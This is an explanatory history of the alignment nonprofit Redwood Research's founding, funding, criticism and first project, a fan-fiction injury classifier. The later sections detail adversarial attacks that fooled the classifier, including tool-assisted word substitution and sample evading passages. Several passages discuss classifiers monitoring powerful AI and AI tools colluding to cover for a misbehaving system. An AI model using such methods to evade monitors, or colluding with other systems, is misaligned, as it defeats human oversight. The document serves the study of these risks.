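# The founding and early years of Redwood Research, 2021 to early 2023

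## How was Redwood Research set up, and who paid for it?

Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, especially when those systems are more capable than people. It began this work in mid-2021 and had a staff of ten by October. Buck (2021), in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, invited readers of an online forum to question Redwood's leaders, who were Nate Thomas, chief executive; Buck Shlegeris (who posted as Buck), chief technology officer; and Bill Zito, chief operating officer and software engineer. Thomas also sat on the three-person board with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the organisation that would give Redwood most of its money.

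Concern about alignment stems from the possibility that developers will one day build AI systems that can outthink people. Such a system, if it had the wrong aims, could do irreversible damage, including causing human extinction. In 2021, many of the people working on alignment for this reason came from two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalists. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with the resources they have, was a main source of money and staff for alignment research. The rationalist community had grown up around the forum LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Redwood called itself a longtermist lab, meaning that it gave great weight to effects on the far future.

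In October 2021, Redwood's leaders guessed that only about 100 people did alignment research out of concern for a catastrophe: some 30 in organisations devoted to it, 30 in industry labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind, 30 in universities and 10 on their own. The dedicated organisations included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work was mostly conceptual and had little to do with current machine learning, and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano ran and which worked on theory. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled a sparser field, with less work in industry and universities than the 2021 guess suggests. Shlegeris said that MIRI had more or less given up on its main technical programme, and that beyond it there were scattered academics and graduate students, whose supervisors had seldom thought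 hard about the risk of an AI takeover. Redwood's leaders also thought in 2021 that another 30 to 100 people would start on alignment if the right institutions existed, which gave them a reason to found a new one.

### From another project to a research lab

Redwood grew out of an earlier project. Shlegeris recalled that in mid-2021 he and several others decided to stop working on it and take up empirical alignment research, which means experiments on working AI systems. He did not name the project, and nobody else seems to have done so publicly.

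The switch was quick. Shlegeris recalled that Redwood then had about six people, who all went to work on one project, an attempt to train a language model that would never describe an injury. According to the EA Forum's entry on Redwood, the project began in early August 2021. Shlegeris described it publicly on 21 September, and the question session followed two weeks later.

Siviq, a website that republishes the tax returns of American nonprofits, lists Redwood's year of formation as 2021 and its legal domicile as Delaware. Redwood has 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for charitable, scientific and educational bodies, so donors can deduct their gifts. The returns don't show when the exemption was granted, but ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* has returns for Redwood as an exempt organisation from 2021 onwards. When someone asked in October 2021 whether investors might eventually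 profit, Redwood said it had no such plans. Its leaders thought it less likely than OpenAI to add a for-profit arm, though they could imagine charging industry labs for help in aligning their models.

None of the three founders had made a career in machine learning research. Shlegeris has a computer science degree from the Australian National University and came to Redwood from MIRI, according to Redwood Research's staff page. He learned web development at a coding bootcamp at 19 and worked as a software engineer for about three years, at PayPal and the hiring company Triplebyte among others, before joining MIRI in 2017. He spent much of his time at MIRI on outreach and recruitment, which he considered an asset. He said in 2021 that starting an alignment lab took someone who could deal with funders, offices and tax forms and someone who could lead research, but that it also helped a great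 deal to know many people in effective altruism to hire or ask for advice. Thomas has a doctorate in physics and published some machine learning papers while earning it. Zito's earlier career is the least documented of the three, though his job title mentions software engineering.

The two outside directors, Christiano and Karnofsky, had more standing in the field. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and he proposed one of Redwood's first projects. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker with close links to effective altruism. Intellispect, another site that excerpts tax returns, lists both men as unpaid officers working two hours a week in 2022, Christiano as secretary and Karnofsky as treasurer. Thomas, Shlegeris and Zito worked full time and earned about $274,000 each that year.

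### The money

Most of Redwood's early money came from Open Philanthropy. An early notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists two grants to Redwood totalling $8.79 million. A later notice from Open Philanthropy lists four grants in 2021 totalling $9.42 million, so two smaller grants, together worth $630,000, seem to have followed. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy added $10.7 million over 18 months. All of this was general support, which Redwood could spend as it saw fit.

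The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, had also given Redwood nearly $1.3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, granted $6.6 million, but FTX collapsed in November 2022 and Redwood never received the money.

According to ProPublica, Redwood received contributions of $13.9 million in 2021 and $11.97 million in 2022, which comes to about $25.9 million. Even if Redwood booked all of its grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund by the end of 2022, they account for only $21.4 million of this. At least $4.5 million therefore came from other sources, and the public returns do not name donors.

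Redwood took in much more money than it spent in 2021. It spent $2.3 million and finished the year with net assets of $11.6 million. In 2022 its spending rose more than fivefold to $12.8 million, slightly more than that year's income. Redwood had 38 employees by then. About $5.1 million of the 2022 spending went to salaries and another $2.1 million to premises.

Redwood's premises were large because it also ran Constellation, an office shared with several other organisations. Roughly a third of the $21 million in known grants, or $7 million, went to Constellation, leaving about $14 million for Redwood's own operations and research. Thomas later confirmed this proportion and objected when people compared Redwood's research output with the full $21 million.

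### The critique of March 2023

In March 2023 a group of anonymous writers published a long critique of Redwood, the first of a planned series on alignment organisations. They had talked to current and former staff and to people who had spent time at Constellation, and some of them had seen unpublished research. They spent at least 50 hours on the piece, sent Redwood a draft beforehand, and corrected the text for several days after publication. Their figures for grants match the public notices, apart from some rounding. Their reports of private conversations are harder to judge, because readers knew neither the writers nor their sources.

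The critics argued that Redwood got too much money too early. When Open Philanthropy made its first grants, Redwood had almost no track record beyond its founders' reputations. Its endorsements came from people connected to Redwood or its funder: Christiano, who sat on its board; Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy; and Nate Soares, who ran Shlegeris's former employer. Yet Open Philanthropy gave Redwood far more than it gave any other nonprofit lab except OpenAI, which received a $30 million grant in 2017. One reader of the critique compared Redwood with technology start-ups, which typically raise about $2 million for their first year or two and only then about $10 million.

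The critics mainly compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at the University of California, Berkeley, which had about $3 million a year and 24 research staff. Redwood had 3.5 times as much money and between 6 and 15 researchers, depending on the month, and the critics did not believe that its research was 3.5 times as good. The multiple is somewhat unfair because a third of Redwood's money was for Constellation, and without that the multiple drops to about 2.3. Redwood also paid two to three times what academic labs pay (though less than the for-profit labs it competed with for engineers), which could explain most of the remaining difference in funding. The critics conceded that the comparison by headcount looked better for Redwood, since only about half of the Berkeley group worked on catastrophic risk. They still thought that Redwood could have produced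 at least the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years, with more senior staff and slower growth.

The critics suggested, without claiming to know, that conflicts of interest were part of why a careful funder would overpay. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy while serving as Redwood's treasurer and sitting on its board. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff worked from Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space. These payments seem to have been small beside the grants, since Redwood reported no income from services in 2022 and about $344,000 in 2023. The shared office mattered more as a source of information. Open Philanthropy could follow Redwood's plans and results through the office and the board, so Redwood had little need to publish to win its next grant, but funders without that access had much less information to judge it by.

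Critics worried that Open Philanthropy had to judge an organisation that its own co-chief executive, Karnofsky, helped to govern. Nick Beckstead, not Karnofsky, investigated the 2021 grants, but this only partly meets that worry, because Beckstead worked for an organisation that Karnofsky co-led. Redwood's return for 2024 describes another safeguard, under which a director with a financial interest in any contract must disclose it, and a majority of the disinterested directors and officers must approve the deal. That rule protects Redwood against its own directors and doesn't address the critics' worry about Open Philanthropy.

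Thomas replied publicly to the critique. He agreed that Redwood had tried to grow too quickly and called this its most important error so far. He added that Karnofsky and Cotra had raised the same concern with him several times. He did not address the conflict of interest, but in this case the tie between funder and grantee provided some of the oversight expected of a board member. People from Open Philanthropy warned of a problem early, and Redwood's management went ahead anyway. Thomas gave no dates, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy committed its $10.7 million before or after those warnings. On value for money, he said that most of what Redwood hoped to achieve would come in a future where it produced more research per dollar than it had so far.

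Other readers defended Open Philanthropy. One pointed out that it is normal and even responsible for a funder to sit on a grantee's board, and that FTX's investors had looked negligent after the collapse for not taking board seats. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the grants had taken much money away from others. He argued that Open Philanthropy had more money than it knew how to spend and would not have given much more to other labs if Redwood had never existed. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part-time and whose own lab had a grant from Open Philanthropy, replied that grantmakers' time was scarce then, and that Redwood had probably used a good deal of it. He knew of academics who seemed to him obvious candidates for funding but had not received any. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy responded that nobody had decided against funding those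 academics, and that the grantmaker had been slower to contact them than was ideal.

Nanda's argument answers the charge of waste better than the charge of bias, since a funder with money to spare can still be too generous to people it knows well. No public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy was too generous to Redwood. Its close ties to Redwood gave it unusually good information about the organization but also an unusually weak claim to be impartial. Those ties changed over the following months. Christiano left Redwood's board in June 2023 and Karnofsky left in November, while Cotra became a director that year and stayed until August 2024.

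## What did Redwood say it would do, and whom did it hire to do it?

In October 2021 Redwood's leaders set out their plan on the EA Forum and LessWrong and spent several days answering questions. Shlegeris, posting as Buck, gave most of the answers on the EA Forum. Redwood planned to work on prosaic alignment, which assumes that developers will build powerful AI with roughly today's machine learning methods. It would mostly do applied research, taking existing ideas for aligning AI and finding out how to make them work in practice. It would leave to others most of the theoretical work of figuring out what a method for aligning very capable AI could look like in principle.

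Amplification is an example of an idea that theorists propose and experimenters have to test. A person answers questions with the help of an AI system, and developers train a new system to imitate the answers. The person then uses the new system to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In theory, this could produce a very capable system that has only learned to imitate people with trustworthy assistants. To test this, experimenters have to pay people to write answers, check the quality of their work, and find out whether the best ways of training AI fit the cycle.

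Redwood's leaders wanted to choose projects with superhuman AI in mind. Before taking up a class of techniques, they planned to ask whether it could help align highly capable systems or was a dead end. They also expected to fix problems in current models, because they thought working on something concrete was healthy for researchers.

### Pressure and inconvenience

Redwood did not intend to build advanced AI itself, so one reader asked how it would influence the labs that did. Shlegeris relied on a simple model in which a lab will use a reliable alignment technique if the pressure to do so is greater than the inconvenience. The pressure can come from the lab's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers, as it does when companies spend money on animal welfare or the environment.

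A technique can be inconvenient even if the AI it produces is just as capable and cheap to train. Shlegeris imagined that developers could only build an aligned system in Haskell, a programming language with less room for bugs than Python. Machine learning isn't inherently harder in Haskell, but all the existing tools are in Python, and a lab would be extremely reluctant to rebuild them. Other techniques might need complicated procedures, independent teams whose warnings the lab takes seriously, or skills that labs lack. Shlegeris had the impression that machine learning researchers disliked dealing with human labellers and so underused methods that depend on them.

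Applied research was supposed to reduce the inconvenience. If researchers had already tried a technique on a small scale, a lab could be fairly confident that they had found the practical problems, and it could hire people who had used it. Shlegeris compared this to a fire drill. Every year, researchers would apply the best available techniques to the most capable models, so that experts would be ready whenever a lab built AI that matched people in every area.

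Shlegeris guessed that about 30% of the risk of an AI accident came from cases where researchers more or less solved the alignment problem in time but labs did not use the solution. He thought applied research would help little if a lab felt almost no pressure to use the solution, or if the technique left its AI far behind the competition. It would matter most where a lab cared somewhat but found the technique too much trouble. Redwood had no plans to increase the pressure on labs, though Shlegeris said he wouldn't be shocked if it eventually did.

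He also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 25%. He thought it might fall to 15% if the field produced twice as much alignment research and rise to 35% if it produced half as much, but he admitted that he had just made up those two figures.

The plan depended on theorists elsewhere. Shlegeris said he would be fairly surprised if anyone could find techniques he trusted without more theoretical progress. Around the same time, he gave about a 30% chance that theorists would find a scheme that clearly solved most of the problems with existing ones before human-level AI arrived. By his own estimate, Redwood would probably have to work with ideas that had serious known flaws. It could still make those ideas work as well as possible, a more modest aim than getting a solution ready for use.

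The plan also worked best if AI systems did not collude. Redwood's first project was an early step towards methods in which AI tools would help people find another system's failures, but a tool that colluded with that system could cover for it when it behaved badly. Shlegeris thought collusion was plausible, especially if developers could afford to train these systems from scratch only a few times, because the systems they used would then be very similar.

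Redwood also had to find problems that it could study in 2021 and that industry would not solve anyway. Researchers can only test a technique in miniature if current models have some version of the problem. But Shlegeris thought that if most of the alignment problem appeared in weaker systems, people who were not particularly concerned about catastrophe would do much of the work on it. He already expected this of research on training models with human feedback, which companies needed for practical reasons. One reader asked how likely ordinary machine learning research was to solve Redwood's problems while pursuing better performance, but nobody from Redwood seems to have answered.

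### The case for a separate organisation

Another reader asked what it would take for the field to employ a thousand researchers and engineers. Thomas replied that it needed more workable projects, more institutions where people could coordinate, and more people. Redwood would focus on providing such an institution. It would collect project ideas from alignment researchers elsewhere, hire people to carry them out, and give those people managers and support. Each project needed a convincing explanation of how it was relevant to aligning superintelligent systems.

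Thomas's main argument for a separate organisation was focus. He thought researchers easily drift away from the core problems of alignment, and he cited the common advice that start-ups should concentrate on one thing. He acknowledged a separate lab might lose contact with the best machine learning researchers and the latest technology. He therefore thought industry labs were also a reasonable bet, with less risk of failure but less chance of great success.

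If the field grew from about 100 people to 1,000, Thomas could imagine 500 of them in alignment organisations, 300 in industry labs, 100 in universities, 50 working independently and 50 in government. He called this wild speculation. By his figures for 2021, the alignment organisations would have to grow about 17-fold, while the number of academics would slightly more than triple. He guessed that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work that was possible with the models of the time, so he did not think the field had to wait for better AI.

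Shlegeris was also pessimistic about universities. In his experience, people who did alignment research that excited him had nearly always first spent a very long time thinking about the risk and discussing it with others who were interested. Funders in effective altruism had often tried to get academics to work on their topics and found it difficult. He thought it might be better to employ researchers directly or make specific grants. This was a reason to set up a lab like Redwood, but also a reason to recruit from a group with few senior machine learning researchers.

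A reader then asked Shlegeris to imagine that it was 2027 and that Redwood had spent hundreds of researcher-years without being useful. He offered three explanations:

- Redwood did its research badly, perhaps because it organised projects poorly, had bad infrastructure or could not hire a kind of person it needed.
- Redwood did its research well, but the projects failed. Shlegeris was unsure whether to count this as a failure, since negative results can be informative. It would look worst if Redwood could have foreseen the result.
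- The projects succeeded but were of no use, perhaps because Redwood's leaders were confused about the alignment problem. Shlegeris called this a big risk.

He expected that if Redwood failed, it would most likely do so before spending a hundred researcher-years. He added that part of its value lay in training people, including those whom other organisations might poach, so Redwood would fail completely only if the training failed too.

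### Endorsements and rivals

Redwood presented itself to people who already worried about AI. It called itself longtermist, announced its work on their forums, and ended its posts by inviting readers to apply for jobs. The anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (March 2023) quoted endorsements of Redwood from well-known people in the field. Christiano saw a good chance that Redwood would significantly increase the amount of useful applied alignment work over the next five to ten years. Cotra called the team experienced and competent in software engineering and its management. Soares, who ran MIRI, ranked Redwood among the very best places for alignment research that used machine learning.

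These were judgements of Redwood's promise, since it had not yet finished a project, and Cotra praised its engineering rather than its research. Christiano disclosed some of the personal ties in November 2021, writing in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project* that he had proposed the project, sat on Redwood's board and might be biased. MIRI helped Redwood recruit by telling supporters in its *October 2021 Newsletter* that it was quite excited about Redwood's work and encouraging them to consider applying for jobs there.

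Redwood's main rival for staff was Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees had recently founded. In the 2026 podcast by Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalled that the two organizations were competing for several hires and that he wanted Redwood to become the obvious place for AI safety researchers to go. At the time, he felt that Anthropic was somewhat dishonest in how it pitched itself to candidates and presented its work, and that Redwood had to compete by projecting strength and competence. He now considers that approach a foolish mistake. He thinks Redwood should have held itself to very high standards of accuracy and honesty and attracted people who cared about them.

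Shlegeris was recalling a competitor some years after the events, and he gave no specific examples of what Anthropic had done. He mentioned the rivalry to explain why Redwood's first report on its project was too positive. Redwood's public posts from the autumn of 2021 show little sign of the same pressure. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) published his model's worst failures, called them "kind of bad" and invited readers to find more. In the question session he volunteered that Redwood might turn out to be incompetent. If Redwood exaggerated its strength that autumn, it probably did so more in conversations with candidates than on the forums.

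### The first staff

In September 2021 the full-time technical team consisted of Shlegeris, Thomas, Daniel Ziegler, Seraphina Nix, Ben Weinstein-Raun and Adam Scherlis. Five other people, including Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and Tao Lin, had made technical contributions, and Redwood paid contractors to label text. Shlegeris named Ziegler and Schmidt-Nielsen as the people with the most relevant machine learning experience. Ziegler had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and on several of OpenAI's alignment projects. Many of the others had done research before, and some had published machine learning papers. The team sought research advice most often from Christiano and Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt, the other speaker in the 2026 podcast, started at Redwood around December 2021.

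Redwood wanted two kinds of technical staff. Machine learning engineers and researchers would, for example, add gradient clipping, which limits how far a single training step can change a model, and then search for the settings that worked best. They also needed to know enough statistics to judge whether an estimate was biased. Infrastructure engineers would, for example, build a website where contractors could compare two pieces of text, or work out how to train a large model on several machines. Shlegeris said some people qualified for the infrastructure work without much professional experience because they had programmed a lot as a hobby.

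Much of Redwood's hiring was for non-research roles. On 29 November 2021, Zito and a co-author posted *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*, which listed the roles in order of how much Redwood wanted more applicants. A generalist for Redwood and Constellation came first, then research and engineering staff, then an operations manager, a "member experience manager" and a sous chef for Constellation. The next spring, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles (Operations and Technical)* described Redwood's mission as "aligning superhuman AI". The four roles Redwood most wanted to fill were all in operations: two managers and an IT analyst for Constellation, and someone to lead recruitment and MLAB, Redwood's training course. Redwood offered health insurance and catered lunches and dinners, and it considered applicants who needed visas.

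Thomas wrote in 2023 that Redwood had scaled up too quickly, partly because it didn't have an extremely clear idea of what kind of research it wanted to produce. During the expansion, he had worried that waiting for such clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute, but he had since decided that this was wrong.

### Pay and work trials

In 2021 Redwood usually paid its staff entirely in salary, since a nonprofit has no shares to offer. Shlegeris said Redwood was still unsure about its pay policy but wanted to offer enough to attract people from outside effective altruism, because almost all the talent was outside the movement. According to the critics, Redwood nevertheless hired almost exclusively from within it.

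The critics estimated that a junior or mid-level research engineer earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year at Redwood, and that a comparable person would earn $200,000 to $500,000 at a for-profit lab and $40,000 to $50,000 at a university in the area. By these figures Redwood paid at least three times the academic rate, above the critics' general estimate of two to three times. Redwood's pay was not unusual for an alignment organisation, though. For early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered researchers $150,000 to $400,000, depending on experience. Redwood's typical pay in operations and recruitment was $100,000 to $170,000, according to an undated notice from the organisation. Pay for researchers has since risen a great deal, and by 2026 Redwood was advertising a research post for people with at least five years' experience at $350,000 to $850,000, according to the *Redwood Research* page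 on 80,000 Hours, a careers site popular in effective altruism.

Redwood often tried people out before offering them a permanent job. Many organisations in effective altruism do this, but the critics said that such trials usually last a few weeks, while some of Redwood's lasted several months, with the longest that they knew of lasting four. Several people had found the pressure and uncertainty of their work trials stressful. The critics accepted that a trial is one of the more reliable ways to find out whether a person and an organisation suit each other, but they asked Redwood to standardise the length and make job offers sooner. Their evidence came from private conversations, so it doesn't establish how common the long trials were. The peak of 15 researchers in their count includes people on work trials, so it overstates Redwood's permanent research staff.

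### Did Redwood need senior researchers?

In October 2021 a reader asked whether Redwood's projects needed leaders with a strong record in machine learning. Shlegeris thought most of the research Redwood wanted to do did not require the field's top people. In his view it required some skill in getting a model to perform better at a task, some thought about how the task resembled the alignment of much more capable AI, and many small decisions, such as how to give feedback to labellers. He compared Redwood's projects with OpenAI's work on training models to summarise text from human feedback, and thought Redwood had similar expertise to the OpenAI team, whose leader, Christiano, was advising Redwood. He conceded that some kinds of research would be hard for Redwood, but he did not expect other researchers to ignore its results because it lacked famous names.

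The critics of 2023 disagreed, and struggled to think of any research organisation that had produced substantial results without senior leaders experienced in machine learning. Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered comparable to a newly finished doctorate, the usual minimum for a research scientist at a major AI lab. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning had recently left Redwood. Christiano and Steinhardt had much more experience, but they only advised part-time. The critics thought this lack of experience had contributed to at least two disruptive changes of direction, and that Redwood could have saved time and money on its first project by reading more of the literature and consulting specialists.

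Thomas replied that Redwood had reviewed the literature and discussed the proposal with experts at the start. He said it had made important mistakes, but not because it failed to understand the state of the field.

Steinhardt defended both Shlegeris and the choice of project. He considered Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning, weaker than them at experiments but very strong conceptually, and overall comparable to a research scientist at a top machine learning university. Some of the critics revised their opinion of Shlegeris after reading this. Steinhardt also argued that when an ambitious project fails, it is easy to claim that the failure was predictable. Colleagues had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had taken too long to notice that its methods were not working.

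Steinhardt had worked with the team, so he knew its abilities better than the critics could, but as an adviser he was not a neutral judge. His defence also supports part of their case. He said that Shlegeris would do best alongside a good experimental researcher, or after gaining more experience, and that unfamiliarity with the literature had slowed the later stages of the project, when the team spent a few weeks stuck on a problem that specialists already knew. In the podcast, Greenblatt similarly attributed many of Redwood's mistakes in its later interpretability research to poor judgement about how to direct research, including when to give up on an idea. A full-time senior researcher might have supplied some of that judgement. Shlegeris's answer in 2021 had dealt mainly with the skills needed to carry out a project, and much less with deciding when to stop one.

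## What was the first project, and did it work?

Redwood began its first project, which Christiano had proposed, in early August 2021. The team took a language model trained to continue fan fiction and tried to stop it from ever adding an injury, while keeping the stories nearly as good. By the standard Shlegeris set in *Redwood Research’s current project*, people comparing the new system's continuation of a story with the original model's should prefer the new one about half the time.

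### Why injuries in fan fiction?

Redwood chose injuries arbitrarily, as a stand-in for much worse failures. It wanted a simple kind of failure that ordinary people could recognise and small models could mostly avoid.

Ziegler, who led Redwood's adversarial training team, explained the reasoning in an August 2022 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He divided the alignment problem into two parts, a division he credited to Christiano. First, people will struggle to judge whether a very capable AI has acted well, because they will want it to do things they cannot do themselves. Second, even a good way of judging actions may be too slow or expensive to apply to every action, and a single bad action could be irreversible. The injury project dealt only with rare, irreversible failures.

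Christiano spent most of his own time on the problem of judging actions, but he thought preventing rare catastrophes was also very important. He wanted developers to put an AI through huge numbers of simulated situations in which it might try to do harm, so that they could safely observe its failures and, in many cases, train it to avoid them. He hoped that AI companies would one day have large teams doing only this, and he thought they would do it better if people had already practised for years on weaker models. Redwood's day-to-day work seemed to him like an early version of that work.

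Redwood imagined a powerful system that must never take a certain kind of action, such as deceiving its creators. People could recognize such an action by examining it at length, but they could not examine everything the system did. They would train a fast classifier to imitate their judgement. It could reject many harmless actions, provided that it never let a dangerous one through and the system remained useful. In the fan fiction version, an injury counted as the catastrophe, and paid contractors supplied the slow judgement.

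Christiano pointed out a weakness in the analogy. A story model that describes an injury does so by mistake, whereas the AI he worried about would behave well until it had a chance to do harm. He guessed that such differences made the project about half as useful, rather than a hundred times less useful.

### How the filter worked

The final version of the system took a three-sentence passage and added a fourth sentence. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues describe how they built it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a 2022 paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They took their material from a 300-gigabyte archive of fan fiction and used GPT-Neo, a freely available language model, to write the new sentences.

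Redwood trained an early version of the writing model on the first stories in the archive, sorted alphabetically by file name, and nearly all of these were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a character in a story was asked his name, the model wrote "Alex" about 70% of the time.

Contractors then read each passage and marked whether its new sentence introduced an injury or made an existing one worse. Illness and death counted, as did any injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Fan fiction produced many awkward cases. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, for example, but injuries to vampires did. Contractors could answer "unsure", which Redwood treated as an injury in training because it wanted a cautious classifier.

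Redwood trained its classifier on 166,210 of these labelled examples. About 10% contained injuries, a higher share than in ordinary fan fiction, because the team had searched for violent passages. The classifier scored how likely each new sentence was to describe an injury. If the score was above a set threshold, the system threw the sentence away and had GPT-Neo write another until one passed.

Writing and checking many sentences to get one is slow, so Redwood planned, as a second step, to train a single model to write safe sentences at the first attempt, using the classifier's scores as the reward. Ziegler and his colleagues did not reach this step in their published work. They concentrated on making the classifier reliable and mentioned the single model only as something a developer could add if speed mattered.

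### Making the most of the contractors

Redwood could generate unlabelled sentences very cheaply, but it had to pay people to read them, so Shlegeris thought hard about which ones were worth reading. Suppose the system only accepts sentences that the classifier rates at least 99% safe. Nobody needs to check sentences rated below 99%, since the system will reject them anyway. Among the rest, the best place to look for mistakes is just above 99%. If the ratings are accurate, 1,000 sentences rated 99.1% safe will contain about nine injuries, and 1,000 rated 99.9% safe will contain about one, so a contractor who reads the first group will find mistakes nine times as often. The ratings from Redwood's early classifier were far from accurate, so the real advantage may have been different.

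Shlegeris found that cleverer ways of looking for the classifier's mistakes shared a problem, because any good clue to the mistakes could also be used to correct them. For instance, Redwood could ask contractors to read the sentences that its classifier labeled safe and a second model labeled dangerous. But if the second model detected something that the classifier missed, Redwood could simply use both models in the filter. Such clues still had some use, because running several models on every sentence would take too much computation in practice.

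A similar calculation showed how to measure quality efficiently. Suppose a share *p* of the original model's sentences would pass the filter. In those cases the filtered and unfiltered systems both pick at random from the acceptable sentences, so each should win half of the comparisons. In the remaining cases the filter replaces the original sentence, and people prefer the replacement with probability *q*. The filtered system therefore wins with probability *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*q*.

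If 90% of the original sentences pass the filter and people prefer the replacements 40% of the time, the filtered system scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49. That is only one percentage point below even, although the replacements are clearly worse than the originals. Redwood also only needs to pay people to judge the 10% of cases where the filter changed the sentence.

The result depends heavily on the choice of passages. Shlegeris noted that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to lead to an injury, so a filter can score well on random excerpts even if it makes fight scenes much worse.

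### Attacking the classifier

By 20 September 2021 Redwood had a working filter and a list of its worst failures. In one, a character aimed a gun at a man and pulled the trigger, and the next sentence said only that this had the expected effect. The filter classified the passage as safe. When Redwood let the writing model continue the story, the continuation implied that someone had been hurt, so the failure did not come only from a model being too weak to follow the plot.

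Redwood then turned to adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. It did this in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote their own passages describing injuries and tried to get a low score from the classifier. This gave Redwood 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 reworded these passages. Redwood kept the versions that the classifier had passed as safe and had people label them, which added 12,514 examples.
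- Contractors rewrote violent passages with the help of a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested alternatives. This added 4,904 examples.

The labellers disagreed with the attackers about some of these examples and judged that they contained no injuries. Redwood trained a new classifier after each round. For the final comparison, it trained every classifier on the same number of examples, so that later ones could not do better just because they had seen more text.

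### The results

Redwood tested the classifiers on 100,033 new sentences that followed ordinary fan fiction passages. People judged that 2,447 of them, or 2.4%, contained injuries. The baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, and the classifier with all three rounds of it each missed two of these injuries. One of the intermediate versions missed three.

An earlier version of the paper, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), gives the corresponding failure rates for the whole system. Filtering with the baseline classifier cut the share of sentences describing injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. With the final classifier the estimate was 0.002%, but the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Among the sentences that at least one classifier missed, Redwood's researchers thought only one clearly described an injury, and the final classifier caught it. This is too little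 evidence to show that adversarial training helped on ordinary stories.

The low failure rate came mostly from an extremely strict threshold. The system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury, which meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless sentences too. Quality hardly suffered, since people preferred the final system's sentences 49.4% of the time. By the formula above, the replacements therefore won roughly 48% of their comparisons. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so a filter can reject many harmless sentences and still find a good one. Ziegler and his colleagues acknowledged that this may be less true of other tasks.

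Adversarial training made more difference when people were deliberately trying to fool the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took, on average, to find a failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to beat the classifier, though they could still do it in under half an hour. The remaining failures also seemed somewhat less serious, but a single researcher rated them, using only ten examples per classifier. The worst example from the baseline classifier involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst from the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died.

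Redwood had hoped to reach the point where nobody could find a failure. When Filan asked about the results, Ziegler called them "a little bit disappointing". He said the classifier had improved against the kinds of attack Redwood had trained it on, but probably not much against others.

### How Redwood corrected its first report

Redwood had announced the results in May 2022 in a blog post that made the project sound more successful than this. For example, Redwood wrote that finding a failure with the tool was about 1,000 times cheaper than finding one by reading random sentences. One reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do much better than random reading. The first version of the paper had a fairer comparison, which put the tool's advantage at a factor of ten, but this was based on an informal trial with one contractor. When Redwood ran a larger experiment, the tool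 made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

Shlegeris recalled in the 2026 podcast that many people complained about the first report and that Karnofsky's criticism was the most helpful. He blamed the report's tone partly on the pressure Redwood felt to look strong. On 17 September 2022 Ziegler, under the username dmz, published a correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. In it Redwood said that it had fallen "well short" of its target and regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood also added a notice to the original post.

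The correction included a new failure that Thomas had found with the tool in about 40 minutes. In the middle of a gentle romantic scene, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and then the sentence turns into an unrelated list of boats and patrol vehicles. The text clearly describes an injury, but the classifier gave that a 0.10% chance, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

Redwood thought it had made several mistakes in training the classifier. It had told contractors to get the lowest score they could for a passage that still contained an injury, so they wrote passages that barely counted as injurious. The classifier saw few blatant failures and did not learn to catch them. Redwood had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors use the same tricks repeatedly. It suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise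 the style of these attacks, and that much of the measured improvement would not carry over to other kinds of failure.

The classifier may also have been too small. It had 304 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training, and it learned little from the adversarial examples. When Redwood tested it at an ordinary threshold of 50% on tool-assisted attacks held back from training, it classified more than 99% of them as safe, although people had judged that most of them described injuries.

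A larger model would probably have done better, but Redwood doubted that using one would have taught it much about alignment. Many failures occurred because the classifier did not understand the story. Scott Alexander's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. A character has to press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs, and in the next sentence the timer runs out. A model that misses the injury here lacks reading comprehension, but Redwood wanted to prepare for AI that fully understood what it was doing. It concluded that it should have counted only vivid descriptions of injuries and trained the writing model itself. A very weak model would then almost never fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill.

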